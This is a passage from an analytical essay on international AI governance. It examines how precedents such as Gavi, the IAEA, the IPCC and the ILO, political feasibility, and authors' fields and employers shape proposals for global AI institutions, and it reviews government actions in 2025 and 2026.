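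Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, has both governments and companies on its board. The board has long had 28 seats, two of which belong to vaccine manufacturers, one from industrialised countries and one from developing countries. The others belong to donor and recipient governments, international organisations, the Gates Foundation, researchers, civil society, independent members and Gavi's chief executive, who has no vote. The two manufacturers can explain what they can produce and at what cost, but they cannot block a decision by themselves.

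Gavi also uses advance market commitments, which Ho and colleagues mention in a footnote. Donors promise to pay a set price for a vaccine that does not yet exist or is in short supply, if it meets a specification and poorer countries want it. This gives companies a reason to invest in vaccines for customers who could not otherwise pay enough.

The Frontier AI Collaborative could do the same for AI. For example, donors might offer $5 a year for each person who used a medical-advice model in Hausa, up to ten million people, if the model passed an agreed test. That would cost them at most $50 million a year, and nothing if no model passed. One or two developers on the board could say whether the test was realistic, though they should not vote on contracts they were bidding on.

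Gavi's methods suit a product that changes little and is beneficial wherever it is used. A vaccine that works today will probably still work in ten years, so donors can safely commit to buying it for that long. A ten-year commitment to an AI model would leave them paying for something obsolete, unless the contract required regular upgrades. More vaccine is also nearly always better, while Ho and colleagues themselves warn that wider access to powerful AI may spread its dangers. Borrowing from Gavi would therefore avoid one assumption named in the charge, that only states can be members, but reintroduce another, that the technology changes slowly.

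Gavi was already one of the Collaborative's precedents, so a lack of examples cannot explain why Ho and colleagues did not discuss industry seats on its board. By contrast, none of the Governance Organization's main precedents gives companies a vote, and Ho and colleagues never mention ICANN. They gave companies a fairly definite role in the Collaborative, which had a public-private precedent, but only a label ("multi-stakeholder") in the Governance Organization, which did not. This is some of the better evidence that the choice of precedents affected the design, although governments' reluctance to share binding powers could have produced the same result.

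Maas and Villalobos suggest that future designs could combine the best features of several models. A designer might take the duty to notify from the IAEA's convention, the adjustable limits from the Montreal Protocol and the industry seats from Gavi. The combination would be faster and more open to companies than any of the five usual precedents. It would not solve the problem of agents, because it would still depend on somebody who knew what an AI system was doing and could be held accountable for it.

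## Political feasibility as an explanation

Designers might leave out adjustable limits or company seats simply because they expect governments to reject them. They might also propose familiar kinds of body because states have accepted such bodies before, and omit strong powers because states would not grant them. If so, their precedents reflect what they thought governments would agree to, and knowing the IAEA's history better would not change their designs.

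Political feasibility explains the missing features only if states resist them and authors left them out for that reason. The evidence about states is much better than the evidence about authors.

### Authors who had governments in mind

Ho and colleagues clearly considered what states would accept. They rank monitoring by how intrusive it is. Self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change, is the least intrusive. ICAO and FATF go further by checking countries' regulations, and inspections of large data centres would go further still. They warn that more intrusive monitoring may make consensus harder to reach. They expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, and point out that talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention failed.

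These worries seem to have affected how firmly the proposals are stated more than their content. For example, the proposed Governance Organization would only "possibly" monitor compliance.

Maas and Villalobos's review for the Institute for Law & AI reports a similar objection from Drexel and Depp, who argue that even if an inspectorate like the IAEA could work technically for AI, governments would probably find such intense oversight prohibitively difficult to negotiate. This shows that some critics cared about feasibility, and that other people had proposed an inspectorate anyway.

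The history of arms control gives this explanation some support. As War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts, negotiators failed to agree on a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, and the 1963 treaty covered only the tests that governments could detect from a distance, leaving out underground tests, which required intrusive verification. An author who knew this history might reasonably propose an AI agreement that covered only what satellites and power meters could detect.

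### The regime-complex argument

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the fullest argument about what states will accept. Less than a year after OpenAI's post, it reported that the search for a single institution had faded. It expected a regime complex instead, with overlapping institutions and no single body in charge. Climate governance already works this way, through treaties, the IPCC, development banks, UN agencies and coalitions of cities.

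A regime complex would let institutions divide up the work and choose different members for different subjects. It would also let countries make progress without a treaty, which matters because the Carnegie Endowment thinks treaties will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. The drawbacks are gaps, duplicated work and "forum shopping", in which a government chooses whichever body suits it.

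Much of the argument against a single AI agency is about feasibility. An agency modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) would need nearly every country to join by treaty, and rivalry between Western countries and China and Russia makes that unlikely. But the Carnegie Endowment also doubts a single agency because AI is a general-purpose technology. ICAO could write rules for AI in aviation, and the World Health Organization could write them for medicine. Someone could reject a single agency on those grounds even if every government wanted one.

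### Strong powers in the typologies

Political feasibility does not seem to have decided what went into the typologies, because they include the most ambitious proposals. Maas and Villalobos found that proposals for enforcement were particularly widespread. Turchin and others wanted a UN-backed agency that would amount to a world government for containing AI. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a watchdog with legal authority to intercept and halt unlawful attempts to build human-level AI. Nindler proposed an agency that the UN Security Council could back with force in extreme cases. Dewey suggested an international monopoly on hazardous AI development, but admitted it might be politically intractable.

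These ideas come from a review, so they reflect the field more than Maas and Villalobos's own judgement. The table compares both typologies with what governments have accepted elsewhere.

| Feature | Have governments accepted it elsewhere? | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of national regulators | Yes, in aviation and finance | Included | Included |
| Inspection of sites | Yes, for nuclear material, but reluctantly | Raised as a possibility | Included |
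| Control of inputs | Mostly as limits on other countries | Included, mainly for later | Included |
| International monopoly | No; the Soviet Union rejected one in 1946 | Not proposed | Included |
| Emergency warnings | Yes, after Chernobyl | Omitted | Included |

Political feasibility explains Ho and colleagues' choices fairly well in the first four rows, where their support weakens as governments' resistance grows. It does not explain the last row, because governments have accepted such warnings before. It explains little about the seven-model review, because that review includes everything.

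It is harder than it first appeared to tell whether political feasibility explains the absence of company seats. The Carnegie Endowment points to the International Labour Organization (ILO), a major treaty organisation that sets labour standards and has 187 member states. Each country sends two government representatives, one employer representative and one worker representative to the ILO's annual conference, and all four can vote. Governments agreed to share votes with non-governmental members in this way in 1919 and have rarely done so since. Ho and colleagues do not include the ILO among the precedents for their Governance Organization. If states would accept a similar arrangement for AI, only precedent bias would predict the absence of company seats.

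Treating an institution's powers as simply strong or weak is also a problem. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* presents a monopoly on advanced AI as a way to reduce monitoring. Inspectors would mostly need to find out whether a rival project exists, whereas if many countries may build advanced AI within limits, inspectors have to check what each project is doing. The monopoly would be less invasive, but it could erode national sovereignty, and a government might object more to losing its own AI programme than to admitting inspectors. The paper also finds no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which is a reason for caution about both designs.

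Maas and Villalobos point out that there is a trend towards adapting existing bodies and that the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties. An author guided by what states would accept should therefore have proposed a new committee in an existing organisation, yet dozens proposed new organisations. This is another reason to doubt that authors chose their models for feasibility, although they may have misjudged the politics amid the enthusiasm of 2023.

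### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

Governments have discussed AI a great deal since then but have given international bodies very little power over it. The UN's scientific panel can assess research but cannot require companies to provide information. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created alongside the panel, is a forum for exchanging views and does not make binding rules.

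In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France, which convened the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous expertise easier to obtain and so falls within the Council's responsibilities. The meeting was potentially the most significant step, since the Council can impose obligations on every UN member. But it was a briefing, and the United States, which has a veto, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

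The Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents. It suggests that both countries will cooperate when the subject is limited and no outside body supervises them.

The American government chose self-regulation at home. On 29 September, AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. It recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, according to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026). No public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. Some executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

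At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, António Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and back it with independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

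Guterres can ask for a framework but cannot create one, and allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that he leaves office at the end of December. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that these countries could share. Such pools would be closer to Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative than to an inspectorate.

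A week later, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The G20 is an informal group that includes the United States and China, so it could adopt principles without a new organisation, but it has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. Business Quarter (2026) reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. For now, Britain would therefore have no such law to put the compact into effect.

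Of Ho and colleagues' four models, governments have come closest to building the Commission on Frontier AI, which would have no power over anyone. This supports the claim that states resist giving international institutions strong powers. Authors who expected this resistance judged governments accurately, but the outcome cannot show why authors wrote what they did in 2023.

### How national governments reuse old regulators

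National governments also build on what they already have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of nineteen countries and the European Union. It includes only jurisdictions without a frontier AI developer, which excludes the United States and China. The study covers four subjects: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

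Four in five of the public bodies that handle these matters have mandates older than general-purpose AI. On its own, this figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The technology is so new that most regulators would be older than it even if governments enjoyed founding agencies. The powers of these bodies are more informative:

- Only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law.
- Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI have the power to act on what they find.
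- Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction has a binding rule that makes developers evaluate their models.

Sixteen of the twenty have provisions on at least three of the four subjects, so governments are not ignoring the problem. They prefer guidance to law, and they prefer observing developers to giving them orders. The feasibility account predicts this, though countries with no frontier developer also have less power to give orders.

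The study also shows how reuse can distort a rule. Schwab and colleagues found that duties to report incidents follow channels borrowed from older regimes and fall on whoever those regimes already covered. If a financial regulator takes on AI incidents, it may hear from a bank that uses a faulty model but not from the company that built it. This is close to precedent bias, except that the assumption comes from the government's own institutions rather than an author's analogy. Reusing the old channel may have been the only politically easy option. Feasibility would then explain why the government chose it, though the gap in reporting would still come from the precedent.

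Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where countries can build on existing institutions. The 2026 break-ins by agents at Hugging Face and an Australian health statistics database were an early, mild test of this argument. Governments responded with meetings and a narrow bilateral agreement. A worse incident might get a stronger response, as Chernobyl did, but governments would probably still turn first to the institutions they had.

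### Feasibility can change

Some authors take feasibility seriously and still propose strong rules. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they propose constraints on development and deployment that outsiders can verify and independently audit. The White House commitment, by comparison, leaves audits to the companies' own boards.

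Whether restraint is rational depends on what each country expects to gain by racing alone. A simple game with invented values shows why. Each number is what one country gets from its choice.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above two-thirds. If monitoring gave early warning of cheating, so that holding back while the other country raced was worth 1 instead of 0, *p* would only need to be above one-half. Independent audits could therefore make acceptable an agreement that neither country would sign without them.

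But if racing alone were worth 5, racing would be the better choice however likely the other country was to hold back. People who expect the winner to gain lasting dominance put that value near 5, while those who expect a lone racer to risk losing control of its own AI put it nearer 3. No institution can settle that disagreement by itself, though shared research on the risks might bring the two estimates closer together.

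*Verification for International AI Governance* similarly treats political limits as partly changeable, though it predicts severe political obstacles for some uses, such as AI in mobile weapons. Near-term research and policy could make verification cheaper and reduce governments' security concerns, which would improve the prospects for later agreements. An author who leaves out inspections because states would refuse them today may therefore be right about the refusal but still give poor advice about what to prepare.

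### Choosing a precedent because it looks feasible

Concern for feasibility can also contribute to precedent bias. An author may pick a precedent because it makes a bold proposal look achievable, and then inherit the precedent's assumptions.

Writers often make this argument explicitly. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, write that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Robinson, had earlier called for an International AI Safety Agency modelled on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also uses nuclear names for strong powers, namely restrictions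 on who can get advanced chips.

Past success is some evidence of what governments can do, but it can easily mislead. Governments took forty years to give the IAEA its present powers, so its existence does not show that they would grant similar powers to a new agency from the start. Authors who want to reassure readers have little reason to mention the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectorate. Ho and colleagues did mention the convention's failed talks, which suggests that they were not choosing cases only to reassure readers.

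Other researchers use precedents to find out what is feasible. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), American, Chinese and other researchers use past cooperation to explore how far the US and China could verify AI commitments. Villalobos co-wrote both this paper and the seven-model review. This is a better use of precedent than naming a famous agency, because what the two rivals have let each other inspect bears directly on what they might allow next.

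The combined account also affects what would fix the problem. A longer list of precedents should help if authors choose the IAEA because it comes to mind first, but it will do little if they choose it because officials recognise it, since an obscure air-pollution programme would not reassure those officials. In that case, authors could still check which of the precedent's features their proposal needs. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2024 that people who listed institutional analogies for AI had seldom done this in any detail.

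## Authors' disciplines and employers as an explanation

The other rival explanation is that authors' training or jobs shape what they propose. A physicist may think of CERN before ICAO, and someone at an AI company may prefer bodies that the company would accept. If this explanation is right, authors should handle their own field's questions well and neglect those of other fields.

### The authors of the four models

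Ho and colleagues were mostly political scientists. When their paper came out in July 2023, the eleven authors had these fields and affiliations:

- Political science: Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe (Google DeepMind), Robert Trager (University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI), Allison Carnegie (Columbia University), Margaret Levi (Stanford University) and Duncan Snidal (Nuffield College, Oxford)
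- AI policy: Lewis Ho (Google DeepMind) and Miles Brundage (OpenAI)
- Computer science: Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal and Mila, an AI research institute)
- Data science and algorithmic ethics: Rumman Chowdhury (Harvard's Berkman Klein Center)
- Law and economics: Gillian Hadfield (University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, and a contractor for OpenAI)

Political scientists who study international cooperation ask why governments would join an agreement and whether they would keep it. Ho and colleagues pay close attention to both questions. They suggest rewarding members with access to AI or computing power and discuss governments' fear that others will secretly cheat.

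The authors also drew some of the material from their own research. They cite a study of the Baruch Plan by Dafoe and the historian Waqar Zaidi for the Atomic Development Authority. They cite two sources for the idea of detecting large training runs by watching data centres, and Brundage is the first author of one of them. Academics naturally cite work they know, but doing so is one way an author's background can bring in a precedent.

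The disciplinary account fits Snidal less well. He helped found the Rational Design project, which Wendt criticised for explaining old institutions without showing how to make new ones. The project compared institutions by their membership, the range of issues they covered, centralisation, control over decisions, and flexibility when circumstances change. Ho and colleagues discuss membership and range, but say little about who would control decisions in their Governance Organization, and only briefly suggest remedies for slow rule-making. Snidal also co-wrote *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), which treats handing disputes to a third party as one mark of a highly legalised institution, yet the typology has no procedure for disputes. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain that gap well, though an international lawyer on the team might have insisted on filling it.

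Carnegie's work on secrecy gives mixed evidence for this explanation. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), she and Austin Carson argue that governments and companies often withhold evidence of rule-breaking because sharing it could expose intelligence sources or trade secrets. International bodies that can protect such information therefore learn more. Her expertise could explain why Ho and colleagues deal with confidentiality. But with her on the team, it is surprising that they overlooked the Commission on Frontier AI's need for companies' evidence.

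Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete for companies' business while governments license the regulators and set the results they must achieve. This is one of Hadfield's main ideas for AI governance, but it is missing from the eleven-author paper. Maas and Villalobos's review for the Institute for Law & AI mentions it as a possible example of an entirely new mechanism. Perhaps a group of eleven authors drops ideas that only one of them favours and keeps the precedents everyone recognises. If so, a larger and more varied team could rely more on famous institutions.

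The disciplinary explanation fits state-only membership better. Maas and Villalobos, who both work in international law, count only bodies made up of governments as international institutions. They also use a category that Snidal and Felicity Vabulas developed, the informal intergovernmental organisation. Such categories are useful for studying how governments cooperate, but anyone who starts from them excludes companies before choosing a precedent. The review's narrow definition therefore probably comes more from law and political science than from the IAEA or ICAO.

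### Ten proposals compared

The table gives the authors' fields for ten of the ideas that Maas and Villalobos cover.

| Author | Field | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Turner | Law | ICANN |
| Nemitz | Law | Law of the sea, including its court |
| Chesterman | International law | IAEA |
| Nindler | International law | IAEA and the nuclear test-ban organisation |
| Gutierrez | Public policy | Soft-law programmes; IPCC, Interpol and World Trade Organization |
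| Bremmer and Suleyman | Political science; AI business | IPCC and Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system |
| Slusallek | Computer science | CERN |
| Shavit | Computer science | IAEA and Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Dewey | AI safety research | Baruch Plan |
| The Elders | Politics | IAEA and Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Some of these choices fit the authors' backgrounds. Slusallek, who directs a German AI research centre, wanted an open scientific collaboration. Nemitz wanted a court, and Turner, a barrister, also proposed an international academy for AI law.

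Two lawyers, a computer scientist and a group of former political leaders cited the IAEA, making up four of the ten entries. If field made no difference, about 1.6 of the four lawyers would have cited it, and two did. The authors' policy goals seem to predict their choices better than their fields do. Those who wanted inspections mostly cited nuclear bodies, and the one who wanted open research cited CERN.

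The table is too small to prove much either way. It is a hand-picked selection from dozens of proposals, and it favours authors whose field and precedent are easy to identify. Swapping two or three names could create a pattern or remove one. A fair test would classify all the authors by field before looking at their precedents, then compare only those who proposed institutions with the same function. Without that restriction, scientists might appear to prefer CERN as a precedent only because they want laboratories.

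### Nuclear specialists who doubt the nuclear model

Several nuclear specialists criticize the idea of an IAEA for AI, though they would be its keenest supporters if people recommended the institutions they knew best. Ian Stewart, who works on non-proliferation, and Patricia Lewis, a nuclear physicist who moved into arms control, doubt that safeguards would work for AI. Matt Korda, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, and his co-author Kaushik oppose what they see as plans for a wholesale ban.

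According to Maas and Villalobos, Stewart thinks AI governance could learn more from a less famous part of the IAEA's work, its advisory missions on physical protection, which assess how well prepared a country's regulators are. Someone who knew the agency only by reputation would probably not have thought of these missions.

Critics may be over-represented, because a specialist who agrees with a popular comparison has less reason to write about it. Still, these cases suggest that specialists learn what an institution needs to work, as well as becoming familiar with it.

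Historians have their own reasons to be cautious about precedents. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich draws on her research into the IAEA to argue that history offers lessons but no blueprints. The agency's founders were as uncertain about nuclear energy as policymakers now are about AI, and several people involved in early nuclear policy thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading.

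Röhrlich also rejects a common argument against the nuclear comparison, that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI does not. She writes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line lay, and that drawing it took political, legal and technical negotiation. This weakens Klyman and Piliero's objection but does not refute it, since nuclear inspectors could at least measure how far a country had enriched its uranium.

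Her account also supports the feasibility explanation. She finds that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. An author who copies the IAEA's rules may therefore be mistaking a compromise between governments for the best technical solution.

### What specialists told Microsoft

In October 2023, Microsoft invited specialists on several international institutions to a workshop at its headquarters, and published their chapters the following year. The contributors knew these institutions far better than most people who cite them as precedents.

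| Specialists | Body | Main lessons for AI |
|---|---|---|
| David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, aviation lawyers | ICAO | None stated |
| Christopher Llewellyn Smith, former head of CERN | CERN | Consider attaching a new body to an existing one; companies could be observers or associates |
| Trevor Findlay, nuclear-policy scholar | IAEA | Involve industry from the start; avoid permanent "haves" and "have nots"; let no single country block the launch |
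| Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona, IPCC contributors | IPCC | Ask whether the key evidence is public; consider close links to a treaty |
| Christina Parajon Skinner, law professor | FATF and other financial bodies | Informal bodies are agile but lack accountability, and outside interests can capture them |

None of them recommends simply copying the institution they know. Llewellyn Smith points out that an AI body would probably not need equipment that takes decades to build, so it could start quickly by using another organisation's offices and staff. Findlay thinks AI may be even harder to govern than nuclear technology. He calls the IAEA's long-standing practice of keeping its distance from industry a flaw, and suggests the International Labour Organization as an alternative.

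Liverman and Sokona write that calls for similar panels on AI and other subjects "sometimes idealize or misunderstand the IPCC". They ask whether the most important knowledge about AI exists in an open, peer-reviewed literature, and how a panel could use knowledge held by companies and defence agencies without conflicts of interest or security risks. These questions concern the gap in Ho and colleagues' Commission. Liverman and Sokona had an extra year of debate about AI to draw on, but their questions come directly from how the IPCC works. This is good evidence that studying a precedent more closely can reveal its assumptions.

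Microsoft's own summary praises the IPCC and FATF more than its specialists do. It calls the IPCC an "exemplary model" for building scientific consensus and describes FATF's peer reviews as "nimble and effective", but Skinner reports that FATF has had more difficulty getting countries to comply than the Basel Committee, which sets banking standards. Microsoft's closing list of six lessons does not mention capture or the danger of idealising the IPCC.

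The contributors' training shows in what they notice. The former head of CERN discusses equipment contracts and how members pay, while the law professor worries about unelected officials making rules. Julia Morse, a political scientist who compared all the cases, begins with the problem governments want to solve. If they disagree about whether AI is dangerous, she suggests starting with something like the IPCC. If they agree on the danger and good practice would be enough to avoid it, a standard-setter like the Basel Committee might work. If some countries are likely to ignore the rules, she would look to FATF or ICAO, which rely on others to impose penalties.

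Microsoft chose the contributors and asked them for lessons, so anyone who thought their institution irrelevant to AI had little reason to take part. Microsoft's interest in a role for companies may also have influenced the discussion. Skinner's warning about capture suggests that contributors could still say things Microsoft might not welcome.

### Employers' interests

The four-model typology has eleven authors. Four worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and Hadfield had a contract with OpenAI. A critic might suspect them of designing institutions that would buy from AI companies and protect the companies' secrets but have little power over the companies.

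Parts of the text fit this suspicion. Ho and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to give the AI Safety Project access to their models, but do not discuss whether governments could compel them. The paper lists licensing as a function, but none of its four detailed descriptions gives an international body the power to stop a release.

Chowdhury, who was at Harvard, had proposed a much stronger global body by herself. As Maas and Villalobos describe it, the body would take advice from industry but make binding decisions, and could order companies to change a generative AI model or stop using it. Companies that make or use generative AI would fund it without conditions. The joint paper cites her article but does not adopt these powers. Her co-authors' employers might be the reason, but so might the size of the group, since eleven people writing together often settle on something milder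 than one of them would write alone.

Other passages would not please an AI company. Ho and colleagues warn that companies may price their products out of reach, serve some languages and cultures badly, and restrict access to their models in ways that prevent socially valuable uses. They raise the possibility of inspecting large data centres, and say it may be especially important for rules to cover the countries whose companies lead the field. Six of the paper's authors list no company among their affiliations.

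Microsoft's motives are similarly unclear. It suggests that governments license the companies that provide computing power for AI, including Microsoft itself, and have them verify that developers meet safety standards. That would cost Microsoft money, but it would also make large cloud providers gatekeepers for their customers. A self-interested proposal can still be useful. Röhrlich writes that Eisenhower proposed the IAEA partly to legitimise nuclear technology and draw attention away from weapons, and the agency still became a working inspectorate.

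If a critic treats weak rules as a favour to companies and strict rules as a way to shut out smaller rivals, no proposal can count as evidence against the critic's view. A better test would be to predict that company authors will be vaguest about whatever would burden their own employers most. Compulsory access to unreleased models is probably one such burden, and the typology omits it. But working for Google DeepMind or OpenAI may not explain the omission, because governments also did not give the UN's scientific panel a right to demand companies' data.
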